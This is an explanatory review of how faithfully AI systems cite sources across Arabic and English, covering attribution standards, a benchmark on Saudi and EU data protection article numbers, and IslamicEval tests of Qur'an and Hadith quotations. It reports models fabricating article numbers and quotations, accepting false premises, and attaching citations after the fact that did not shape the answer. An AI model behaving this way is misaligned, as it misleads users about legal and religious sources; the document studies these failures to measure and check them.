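# Whether AI Citations Stay Accurate Across Languages, with Arabic and English as the Main Case

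## What a faithful citation is and how a change of language can break it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often cite sources for what they write, such as web pages, journal articles, articles of law or verses of scripture. Readers take these references as evidence, but sometimes the evidence is missing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Much of the research on such failures uses English questions and English sources. People who ask in Arabic often face a different situation, because the question, the answer and the source may not all be in the same language.

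An attribution is any statement in an answer that ties a claim to a source, whether by link, reference, quotation or a phrase such as "studies show". A citation is an attribution that identifies one source, for example by a link, a document number or an article of a law. The literature uses these words more loosely. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence attached and found that 75% used terms for citing, 62% for attributing and 13% for quoting, often for much the same task.

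Seven studies and evaluations test different parts of attribution across languages. They cover article numbers given from memory for Saudi and European data protection law, quotations of the Qur'an and Hadith, search over mixed Arabic and English documents, the choice between documents in different languages, judgments of whether a source supports a claim in another language, English reports written from Arabic sources, and the sources that consumer AI products show.

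### Support

A source supports a claim when a reader would agree that the claim is in the source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) turned this intuition into a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which later studies have built on. A statement *s* meets the standard for a cited passage *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

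The statement first has to make sense on its own. Rashkin and colleagues use a dialogue about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in which the system answers "he was 25 years old". That sentence has no fixed meaning out of context, so the judge expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". The passage gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but the statement passes because a reader can work out his age from the dates.

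A statement may make inferences of that kind, but every piece of information in it has to follow from the source. If it leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail, it counts as "not fully attributable". *SemanticCite* (2025), a system for checking citations, has a middle grade for such cases, "partially supported". Its example is a claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in the risk of heart disease, cited to a source that reports a reduction of up to 50% in some studies.

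In practice, five annotators judged each item in English in place of the generic hearer, and the majority decided. When the source is in English and the answer is in Arabic, the judge has to read both languages or rely on a translation. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats judging in the user's language and judging in English as separate procedures.

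Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. In *OpenBioRQ*, a test of models that search the biomedical literature, Jeong (2026) reports a model's answer about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 remained at about 91%, which is roughly correct, and named the right trial. But the identifier it attached belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine, so a reader who followed the reference would find no support for the claim. A model can also accurately report a false statement from the document it cites. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their standard, to be measured separately.

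### What a sound attribution needs

Support is the central requirement, but an attribution can fail before a reader gets that far, and an answer can fail by having no attribution where it needs one. A sound attribution meets these conditions:

- The source exists.
- The citation identifies it correctly, so that the title, author, date or number belongs to the source meant.
- A reader can open it.
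- The source supports the claim.
- Any quotation matches the wording of the source.
- No claim that needs a source lacks one.

Fabrication means citing a source that does not exist, or a real one that does not contain what is attributed to it. Jeong uses the word more narrowly, for identifiers that lead nowhere. It helps to keep these conditions apart because wrong papers were far more common than missing ones in Jeong's figures. Of 4,863 citations, only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. An automatic judge (a language model that grades in place of a person) classed 15.9% of the rest as leading to the wrong paper. A judge from a different model family put that share at 10.6%, so the exact share is uncertain.

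A link that no longer works may still cite a page that once existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents on questions in Chinese and English. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and took an archived copy as evidence that the page had once existed. They counted links with no copy as invented, and these made up 3% to 13% of all links. However, the archive's coverage is uneven. If it covers Arabic pages less well than English ones, a dead Arabic link that was once genuine would be more likely to be counted as invented.

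A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored reports from 14 models on whether each link opened, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the specific facts. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the cited statements passed the fact check. That check was strict, since a judge had to fail any statement they were unsure about. But when the team raised the number of tool calls two models made while searching from 2 to 150, the fact-check score fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%, so an evaluator who checked only those would have missed the decline.

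Missing citations are easy to overlook because nothing on the page looks wrong. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer cites three documents for the title, which the user had already supplied, and none for "three months", which is what the user asked. This answer would still score well if only the citations present were averaged.

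### Where the languages come in

A cited answer involves a query language, an answer language and a document language. The query language is the language of the question. The answer is normally in the same language, though the user can ask for another. The document language is the language of the source. If an Arabic question gets an Arabic answer based on an English journal article, the query language is Arabic and the document language is English.

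Each kind of language change makes particular conditions of a faithful citation harder to meet. If a model translates an Arabic article's title into English, the translated title may not appear in any catalogue, even though the article exists. A translated quotation can't match the source word for word, so checking its wording means checking whether the translation is accurate. And an Arabic reader can open a link to an English page, but it doesn't help if they can't read English.

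Where the change of language happens depends on how the system produces the citation. A model that answers from memory generates a title or an article number from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. Most current systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component, the retriever, compares the question with a collection of documents and selects a few passages. The model then receives the question and these passages and writes its answer from them. Schreieder and colleagues note that RAG does not produce citations by itself; developers have to add a way of marking which passage goes with which sentence. A third method is to write the answer first and find sources for it afterward.

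When the question is in Arabic and the documents are in English, a RAG system has to match the question to documents in another language and then put their content into Arabic. A system that attaches sources after writing the answer has to match a finished Arabic sentence to an English passage. When a model cites from memory, any change of language happens inside the model, where nobody can see which language the information came from.

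Even within one language, citation accuracy depends partly on whether citations are written with the answer or added later. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods, mostly using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a fact-checking dataset, citations written with the answer scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the reference citations. Citations added later scored 75% for correctness and covered 74%. A comparison of Arabic and English answers would therefore mislead if the two languages used different methods.

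### Supporting a statement and causing it

A source can support a statement without having influenced it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it is training material that influenced the output. Wallat and colleagues make a similar distinction for retrieved documents: a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on it. If a model writes from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader cannot tell it from one that reflects real use of the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

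The most recent measurement is lower. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the four words were pasted into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. This happened for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The two inputs differed only by the four pasted words, so those words account for the whole shift.

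If matching words can affect citations this way, a model answering in Arabic might tend to cite Arabic passages simply because they share the answer's vocabulary, though neither experiment tested this. Testing what caused a citation requires changing the model's input and running it again, which a reader of a finished answer cannot do. The reader can still check whether the source supports the claim, which is all that "faithful" means in its ordinary sense of true to what the source contains.

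### An invented example

Suppose an English journal article reports that a certain tablet reduced the number of migraine days per month "in adult patients". No one under 18 took part in the trial. Someone asks an AI system in Arabic whether the tablet works, and the system answers:

يقلل هذا الدواء عدد أيام الصداع النصفي لدى المرضى

The Arabic sentence translates as "This medicine reduces the number of migraine days in patients" and is followed by a link to the article. It omits the word "adult", and المرضى ("the patients") includes patients of any age.

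The article exists, and the link identifies it correctly and opens. The answer's only claim has a citation, and there is no quotation to check. The citation fails on support. The statement "according to the article, the medicine reduces migraine days in patients" is broader than anything the article reports, and the missing limit is enough to fail it under the AIS standard. Calling this a fabrication would be too strong, since the main finding is in the source. *SemanticCite* would presumably classify it as partial support, but the missing word would matter to the parent of a nine-year-old with migraines.

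Another trial might show that the tablet works in children too. The Arabic sentence would then be true, but the cited article still wouldn't support it. The citation fails even though the article very probably did cause the sentence, a causal link that post-rationalized citations lack.

Models also drop limits of this kind when the language stays the same, so the switch to Arabic may not be the cause. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, stated the results too broadly in 26% to 73% of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. If the same system also drops "adult" from its English answer, the fault lies in how it condenses research. Either way, the change of language makes the error harder to find, because the parent would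 have to read the English article to notice it.

### Why an Arabic answer may be worse

When citations in Arabic answers are worse than those in English answers, the three possible causes are the language of the question, the language of the documents, and the subjects that Arabic speakers ask about, some of which have few sources in any language.

Asking the same question in two languages shows how the language affects the answer. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected questions of local interest in 31 languages for *MultiLoKo* and also asked models the non-English ones in English. The test measures correct answers, not citations, and the models are now old, but the same design could also be used to test citations. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 6 points higher on average in the local language than in English. Of the questions it got right in at least one of the two languages, it got only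 46% right in both.

*XOR QA* (Asai, Kasai and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough measure of how often a system must cite a document in another language. Its questions came from native speakers, and annotators looked for answers in Wikipedia. For Arabic, 82% of the questions had a short answer in the Arabic edition, and searching the English edition as well raised this to 92%. So for about one question in ten, a system limited to these two editions had to cite the English one, and for a further 8% the annotators found no short answer in either. Arabic did well by comparison; for Bengali, the share rose from 42% to 82%. These figures are from 2020 and cover one encyclopedia, and they are no guide to subjects such as local regulation or regional history.

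Thin documentation is the cause an evaluator can most easily miss. Translating English questions, the obvious method, holds the facts constant but limits the test to questions an English speaker thought to ask. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models on a translated English test and on tests written locally in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The two kinds of test ranked the models in nearly the same order when the local test covered ordinary school subjects (a correlation of up to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). For facts specific to Sweden, the correlation fell to 0.51. The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format may explain part of the drop.

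The causes need different fixes. A model that handles Arabic questions badly needs better training in Arabic, and a retriever that misses relevant English documents needs better matching across languages. Neither fix helps when nobody has published a source on the question. In that case, the sound answer is that no source was found.

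## Article numbers cited from memory in Saudi and European data protection law

When a chatbot cites an article of a law, the citation is a single number that anyone can check against the text, and the correct number is the same in every language. Researchers can therefore use article numbers to separate the effect of asking in Arabic from the effect of asking about a subject that models handle poorly. Alrajeh (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* with 120 questions on two data protection laws, in parallel Arabic and English versions.

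The laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has 99 articles, and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43. Both regulate consent, disclosure, data breaches, transfers abroad and penalties. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and many web pages discuss it article by article. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Saudi law came into force on 14 September 2023, and organizations had a year to comply. Its authoritative text is in Arabic.

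### How the test works

Alrajeh ran the test from 5 to 7 July 2026 on three free models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They had no search tool and no legal text, so they answered from memory. Alrajeh instructed them, in the language of the question, to rely only on the actual articles of the law, and allowed them to reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure. They also gave a confidence score from 0 to 1.

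Each law has 60 questions, of these types:

- Twenty-four direct questions ask which article governs a matter. For transfers of data abroad under the Saudi law, the answer is Article 29.
- Nine questions have a true premise and ask the model to confirm a correct pairing. A question of this type would be whether Article 17 of the GDPR governs the erasure of data, which it does.
- Nine questions have a false premise. One asks whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs breach notification, when it actually covers data portability, the right to take one's data to another service.
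- Eighteen questions have no answer in the law. One asks which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach.

That deadline comes from the Saudi law's implementing regulation, not from any article of the law itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Entry into force of Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law*, so a correct citation would have to name the regulation. Other unanswerable questions concern rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not, or Article 32 of the Saudi law, which an amendment has repealed.

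A program scored the answers against a key. It counted an answer as correct if it gave the right article or the right yes or no, or if it declined to name an article where none existed. It sorted most of the wrong answers into these groups:

- an existing article that is not the right one;
- an article number that the law does not have, such as Article 57 of the Saudi law;
- the repealed Article 32, cited as if it still had content;
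- a "yes" to a false premise, which Alrajeh calls sycophancy;
- an abstention on a question that has an answer.

Alrajeh's fabrication rate counts citations of wrong, nonexistent and repealed articles. It excludes mistaken agreement with a false premise and abstentions, which are unhelpful but safe.

### A large gap between the two laws

The models answered 94% to 100% of the direct GDPR questions correctly, but only 7% to 40% of the direct questions about the Saudi law. They fabricated 60% to 77% of their answers to those Saudi questions.

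| Model | Answers collected | Direct questions, GDPR | Direct questions, Saudi law | All questions, English | All questions, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 of 240 | 100% | 13% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 of 240 | 94% | 7% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 of 240 | 100% | 40% | 76% | 65% |

Across all question types, accuracy was 89% to 93% on the GDPR and 29% to 46% on the Saudi law. The confidence intervals for the two laws do not overlap for any model, even Gemini, with only 55 answers. Of the 90 fabrications in the test, 82 concerned the Saudi law.

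In Alrajeh's results, 40% of the wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was being off by one. In a law of 43 articles, a wrong number picked at random would be that close at most 14% of the time (6 chances in 42). The models also repeated some wrong citations, incorrectly citing Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times and Article 7, on making consent a condition, 10 times. They did not substitute GDPR article numbers, even in 15 answers about rights whose GDPR numbers are well known. The models seem to reproduce the rough layout of the Saudi law but not its exact numbering. This makes the errors harder to notice, because a neighboring article looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know the law well.

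Models also struggle with exact identifiers in other fields. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) checked 2,736 references that the model gave for orthopedic guidelines. About 7% were fabricated and 7% had the wrong year, but 37% had the wrong PubMed number, the code that identifies a medical article. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Islamic law and found a similar pattern. The models hallucinated at rates of up to 73% on tasks that needed exact knowledge of a text, such as listing the conditions of a contract. They did better on tasks that experts consider harder, where they could reason in general terms.

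### Missing provisions, false premises and stated confidence

When asked unanswerable questions, the models correctly declined to name an article 89% of the time for the GDPR and 50% of the time for the Saudi law. The highest fabrication rate in the study was 66.7%, on questions about deadlines that are in the Saudi regulations but not in the law itself. That rate comes from six fabricated answers out of nine, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 93%. The models also invented content in two of four answers about the repealed article. These samples show that the errors happen but are too small to give a good estimate of how often.

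Some of the deadline errors may also be less serious than the fabrication label suggests. The Saudi law covers breach notification, but the 72-hour limit appears only in the regulations. A model that cited the law's article on breaches for the deadline would count as fabricating, even though a reader who followed the citation would still find the right topic.

In Alrajeh's study, models accepted a false premise in 19% of 52 answers and rejected it in 63%. Elmahjub and colleagues found much higher acceptance of false premises about Islamic law. Six of their nine models accepted them more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. The models that accepted more false premises also tended to score lower overall. *HalluScore* (2026), which tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic, also found most of them vulnerable to false presuppositions, though GPT-5 and Claude did better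 than the rest. Alrajeh's figure may be lower partly because of how the question was worded. A model can probably reject a false premise more easily when asked directly whether Article 20 governs breach notification than when the mistake is buried in a longer question.

The models stated nearly the same confidence for fabricated citations as for correct answers, averaging 0.91 and 0.95 respectively. A system that displayed only answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more would still have shown 91% of the fabrications, and a much stricter cutoff would also have removed many correct answers.

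Agreement between models can be more informative. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references and found fabrication rates from 11% to 57%. But when at least three models named the same work, it was real 96% of the time. Agreement may be less reliable for article numbers. Two models are unlikely to invent the same book title independently, but they can easily pick the same wrong article out of only 43, especially if both tend to cite Article 13.

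### How much of a language effect the test could have missed

Alrajeh concluded that Arabic questions did not produce worse citations, contrary to expectation. Nemotron scored 5 points higher in English and Gemini 11 points higher, while GPT-OSS scored 9 points higher in Arabic. These differences cancel out almost exactly when the scores are weighted by the number of answers, leaving about 62% correct in each language. On the unanswerable questions, the models fabricated 30% of the time in English and 31% in Arabic.

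But usage limits on the free services meant that Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers. The order of the questions was random, so the missing answers should not favor either language, but they do make the comparison less precise. The standard error of a difference between two proportions shows by how much. If the overall share of correct answers is *p*, and there are *n* answers in each language, it is

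√(*p*(1 − *p*) × 2/*n*)

For Nemotron, *p* is about 0.6 and *n* about 82, which gives a standard error of √(0.24 × 2/82) ≈ 0.077. A difference must be at least about 1.96 times the standard error to be statistically significant, which here means 15 percentage points. The threshold for GPT-OSS is about the same. For Gemini, with about 27 answers in each language, the threshold is 24 points. Pooling all three models gives about 186 answers in each language and a threshold of 10 points.

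A real gap exactly at the threshold would still go undetected about half the time. A gap would have to be about 21 points for Nemotron or GPT-OSS, or 14 points for the pooled data, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The results are therefore evidence against a large effect of language across the three models taken together. They cannot rule out that Arabic lowers scores by 5 points, or that it lowers them for one model and raises them for another.

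The calculation treats every answer as independent, which is only roughly true because all three models were given the same questions. Comparing each question with its own translation would normally be more precise, but so many answers are missing that Nemotron would have answers in both languages for only about 56 of the 120 questions, and Gemini for about six.

Combining the two laws may also hide an effect of language. Models get nearly every direct GDPR question right, so their accuracy on those questions can barely differ between Arabic and English. If Arabic lowered accuracy by 20 points on the Saudi questions alone, the overall difference would be only 10 points, about the smallest the pooled data can detect. Alrajeh reports accuracy by law and by language, but not for each law in each language, which is the comparison needed to check this.

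The answer key is a smaller concern. Only one researcher checked its 120 answers against the official texts. A mistake in the key would affect both language versions of a question, so mistakes are unlikely to have hidden much of a language gap. They could have made the models look worse on the Saudi law, but only a great many mistakes could produce a gap of about 50 points between the laws.

### Other comparisons of Arabic and English

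Alrajeh's benchmark appears to be the only one that compares how models cite article numbers from memory in Arabic and English. The other recent comparisons measure whether the answer itself is correct, and the larger ones found that models do worse in Arabic.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 120 questions about Islamic worship and family life. Each model had to give the rulings of the four main Sunni schools of law on every question, for a total of 480 answers in each language. All six gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic than in English. GPT-4o fell from 46% to 28% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 41% to 26%. The questions were translated into English from an Arabic encyclopedia, so awkward translated Arabic cannot explain the drop. The task is close to citation because giving the wrong school's ruling is a misattribution, but the models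 did not have to name a text.

The 18-point drop for GPT-4o is larger than any drop consistent with Alrajeh's pooled results, but the scoring may account for part of it. GPT-4o was also the automatic judge, and its grades agreed less well with human grades in Arabic than in English. Most of its drop came from answers that went from fully to partly correct, while its share of completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Scoring an article number doesn't require judging partial correctness, because the number is either right or wrong.

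Atif and colleagues also found that language can change how willing a model is to answer. When the prompt urged the models to admit ignorance, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the questions in Arabic and 20% in English. A shift like this may not show in overall accuracy on Alrajeh's test, because a model that became more cautious in Arabic would do better on the 18 of every 60 questions it should decline and worse on the rest. The nearly equal fabrication rates on unanswerable questions suggest that no large shift occurred.

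*AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) found a smaller gap. The researchers gave five models TruthfulQA, a set of English questions about common misconceptions, and their own manual Arabic translation of it. All five models, including Allam, which was built for Arabic, gave more wrong answers in Arabic. The differences ranged from 2 to 10 points and averaged just under 5. The questions were written for English speakers, which may have favored English. Alrajeh's test would usually miss a 5-point gap, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

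Albahdal, Alawaji and Rassam (2026), in *Hallucination Analysis in Large Language Models for Arabic Question Answering*, found that five models gave almost as many hallucinated answers in English (15) as in Arabic (17). They used only 14 questions and one annotator, so the result is weak evidence for or against a difference between the languages.

On this evidence, asking in Arabic probably makes answers from memory somewhat less accurate, at least in the 2024 and 2025 models that most of these studies used. It is still unclear whether it also makes article citations less accurate. If it does, the effect is much smaller than the difference in accuracy between the two laws.

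### Why Arabic speakers can still get worse citations

Even if the query language made no difference, Arabic speakers could receive far more fabricated citations because they ask about different laws. GPT-OSS was right 91% of the time on the GDPR and 32% of the time on the Saudi law. Suppose users in Riyadh ask nine questions about the Saudi law for every one about the GDPR, and users in Dublin do the reverse. The Riyadh users would get correct answers 38% of the time and the Dublin users 85%. Alrajeh deliberately removes this difference by asking the same questions in both languages. Switching to English would not help the Riyadh users, since the models fabricate Saudi citations in English too.

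Alrajeh attributes the gap between the laws to how much text about each the models saw in training. The study did not measure this, but research on other subjects points the same way. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. The model fabricated about 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on the less widely known binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. All ten models in Naser's study fabricated more often when asked for recent works than for classic ones, and the Saudi law is recent. There is also less material for testing and improving models on Arabic law. *ALARB* (2025), a collection of more than 13,000 Saudi commercial court cases, notes that influential multilingual legal datasets leave Arabic out.

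Comparing only two laws cannot show which of their differences matters most. The Saudi law is newer than the GDPR, has had less international discussion, and was written in Arabic. A fuller test would add an old, much-discussed Arabic law and an obscure English one. If models did well on the added Arabic law and badly on the English one, that would support Alrajeh's explanation.

### Checking every number against the official text

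Alrajeh proposes looking up every cited article in the official text before the user sees the answer. This would require negligible resources and would replace nearly all the fabrications in the test with warnings. To make the lookup easier, Alrajeh plans to publish an index in Arabic and English listing the subject of each article in the Saudi law.

The check is harder in a working product than in the test, where the scoring program already had the right answer. Looking up the number alone would catch only articles that do not exist or that an amendment has repealed. Alrajeh reports that the models mostly cited numbers within the Saudi law's range, so the system would also have to compare the article's subject with the claim. This comparison works well for gross errors. If a model cites Article 13 for transfers abroad, the index shows that Article 13 is about informing people, and the system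 can flag the mismatch.

A subject index is less useful for catching the most typical errors in citing the Saudi law. Neighboring articles often deal with related matters, so a citation that is off by one article may pass. The error about the 72-hour deadline is even harder to catch, because an article on breach notification matches the subject of the claim, and only its full wording shows that it contains no deadline. A reliable check therefore has to test whether the text supports the claim, and it also needs the implementing regulations and an up-to-date record of amendments.

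A simpler safeguard is to show the text of the cited article next to the answer. The official version of the Saudi law is in Arabic, so Arabic-speaking users can read it themselves.

Neither measure supplies the correct article once a citation has failed, so the model also needs access to the law. Search alone does not guarantee accuracy. Elmahjub and colleagues summarize an earlier study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, in which Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's assistant in 33%, although both retrieve legal documents. But a law of 43 articles is short enough to give to a model in full. *Evaluating an AI Model's Qur'anic Recall and Citation* (Maragha, 2026) reports a comparable test with a much longer text, the whole Qur'an. With that text supplied, ChatGPT-5 gave the correct chapter and verse number for 97% of 120 verses in Arabic and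 for all of them in English. Maragha attributes the Arabic errors to a problem in reloading the file.

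## Quotations of the Qur'an and Hadith in Arabic answers

Arabic answers to religious questions often quote scripture, where one wrong letter or vowel may make a quotation inaccurate. Researchers can check each quotation against a fixed Arabic text. Much of the evidence comes from IslamicEval, a competition for systems that detect and correct false quotations in the output of language models.

### Verses, hadiths and their sources

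The Qur'an has 114 chapters and, in the most common count, 6,236 verses. Muslims regard it as the word of God, so misquoting a verse means attributing to God something the Qur'an does not contain.

A hadith is a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. It consists of an *isnad*, the chain of people who passed the report on ("A heard from B, who heard from C, that the Prophet said"), followed by the *matn*, the wording itself. Sunni Muslims treat six hadith collections as canonical and respect Sahih al-Bukhari and Sahih Muslim most. Scholars grade hadiths as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, partly by examining the chain. A reader who sees only "the Prophet said" must find the hadith before looking up its grade.

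The chain also helps to identify a hadith. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a multiple-choice test, includes 1,000 questions about which of the six collections a hadith comes from. It omits the chains because the narrators' names could reveal the answer.

Exact wording matters down to the vowels. Arabic writing either omits short vowels or shows them as small marks (diacritics) above or below the letters. In verse 9:3 of the Qur'an, God and his Messenger (*rasūluhu*) disown the idolaters. If the vowels were changed to make it *rasūlihi*, the verse would mean that God disowns his Messenger too.

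### How IslamicEval 2025 tests a quotation

In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) asked six models 251 Arabic questions and told them to cite evidence from the Qur'an and Hadith. This should have produced 1,506 answers, but one model left five questions unanswered. Experts in Islamic studies highlighted every passage that a model presented as a verse or hadith and marked it correct or incorrect. For each incorrect passage, they supplied the right text, or wrote "wrong" if they could not tell which text it was supposed to be.

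A single error made the whole quotation incorrect. Wrong diacritics and incomplete verses or hadiths counted as errors, but missing diacritics did not. The annotators did not check verse numbers or narrators, so a correctly quoted verse with the wrong chapter number would have passed.

Competing systems had to find the quotations, judge them and correct the false ones. The organizers illustrate these steps with an answer about whether prophets know the unseen, meaning things hidden from people, such as the future. The answer quotes this hadith:

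مفاتح الغيب خمس لا يعلمهن إلا الله

In English, this is "The keys of the unseen are five; no one knows them but God".

The system first has to mark where the quotation begins and ends. This one is 34 characters long, counting spaces. A system that marked only the first three words would get credit for 15 of them. The score for this step treats every character of the answer as part of a verse, a hadith or neither. For each of these classes, precision *P* is the share of characters placed in the class that belong there, and recall *R* is the share of the class's characters that the system found. They combine into

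F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The final score is the average over the three classes, which stops the long stretches of ordinary text from dominating it.

The system then has to decide whether the quotation is correct. This one is incorrect because the reference text has يعلمها where the model wrote يعلمهن. Both words mean "knows them", so the meaning of the sentence doesn't change. The slip is easy to make because another hadith in Sahih al-Bukhari, about five things that only God knows, uses يعلمهن.

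Finally, the system has to return the correct text:

مفاتح الغيب خمس لا يعلمها إلا الله

The organizers first announced that they would score corrections by word error rate, the number of wrong words divided by the length of the correct text. Returning the misquotation unchanged would have counted as a 14% error, because one word in seven was wrong. They later required an exact match instead, so an unchanged misquotation received no credit.

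The same answer contains an invented verse about Solomon. At the last step, a system should respond that no correction exists. But the invented verse ends much like verse 49:18, which says that God knows the unseen of the heavens and the earth and sees what people do. A system that suggested 49:18 would have been marked wrong for a reasonable guess.

The labels do not always follow the organizers' guidelines. The guidelines treat a quotation that stops partway through a verse as an error, but the organizers' example counts such a quotation of verse 27:65 as correct.

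### How often the models misquoted

Taken together, the six models produced 6,808 quotations, and 47% of them were wrong. The share was 40% for verses and 61% for hadiths.

| Model | Verses quoted | Wrong | Hadiths quoted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam 7B | 1,104 | 16% | 654 | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 35% | 372 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 18% | 467 | 37% |
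| Jais 13B | 151 | 58% | 83 | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 93% | 55 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 95% | 564 | 99% |

The averages combine very different results. The Arabic-focused Allam quoted most verses correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B got only 38 of 797 right. All six models are small and most are now old, so the figures don't show how often today's leading systems misquote. The figures also count incomplete quotations as errors, though these mislead readers less than altered ones.

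Every model did worse on hadiths than on verses. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the hadith collections, compared with the short and standardized text of the Qur'an.

Retrieval roughly halved the fine-tuned Gemma model's share of wrong verses. But with retrieval, the model wrote answers almost five times as long and quoted far more, so the average number of wrong quotations per answer rose slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9.

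### Finding false quotations is easier than repairing them

The competing systems were good at finding quotations and judging them, but barely beat a trivial strategy at correcting them.

| Step | Best score | Trivial strategy | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the quotation (F1) | 90.1% | Mark nothing as scripture | 36.2% |
| Judge it (accuracy) | 89.8% | Call every quotation correct | 70.0% |
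| Correct it (exact match) | 68.2% | Say that no correction exists | 67.5% |

Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025), in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, had the best result for finding quotations. They used a reasoning model that could run code, which did slightly better than a smaller model they had fine-tuned, which scored 87.1%. A system built on rules, such as looking for "God Almighty said" before a verse, reached only 67%, because models introduce scripture in too many ways for a list of phrases to cover.

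A team called TCE was the most accurate at judging quotations. Its system searched the reference texts for similar passages, then used a language model to compare them with the quotation. It required a word-for-word match for verses but allowed some variation in hadiths. *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) required hadiths to match exactly. TCE and HUMAIN were almost equally accurate on verses (91% and 90%), but on hadiths TCE scored 87% and HUMAIN 77%. The systems differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that strict matching suits hadiths less well, perhaps because many exist in several genuine versions.

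An accuracy of 90% also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. The score counts passing an invented verse as genuine and flagging a genuine one for review equally, although the first does more harm. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tested whether models can verify Qur'anic citations in images. It found that strong models could, but many open-weight ones tended to make the more harmful mistake of accepting false citations as valid.

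HUMAIN's system was the best at correction, but it beat the trivial strategy by less than one percentage point. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 308 errors, which would make the margin two quotations. The trivial strategy does well because the experts could not identify an original for about two-thirds of the errors. Most false quotations in this test set were therefore closer to inventions than to small slips. A system that tries to correct them risks replacing an invented quotation with a real but irrelevant verse.

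Choosing the right text from a list is easier than restoring a misquoted one. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) describes a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model that detected false answers with an F1 of 93% and picked the verified answer from six candidates 89.5% of the time. That task covers factual answers in general, and a system correcting a real misquotation would not have six candidates to choose from.

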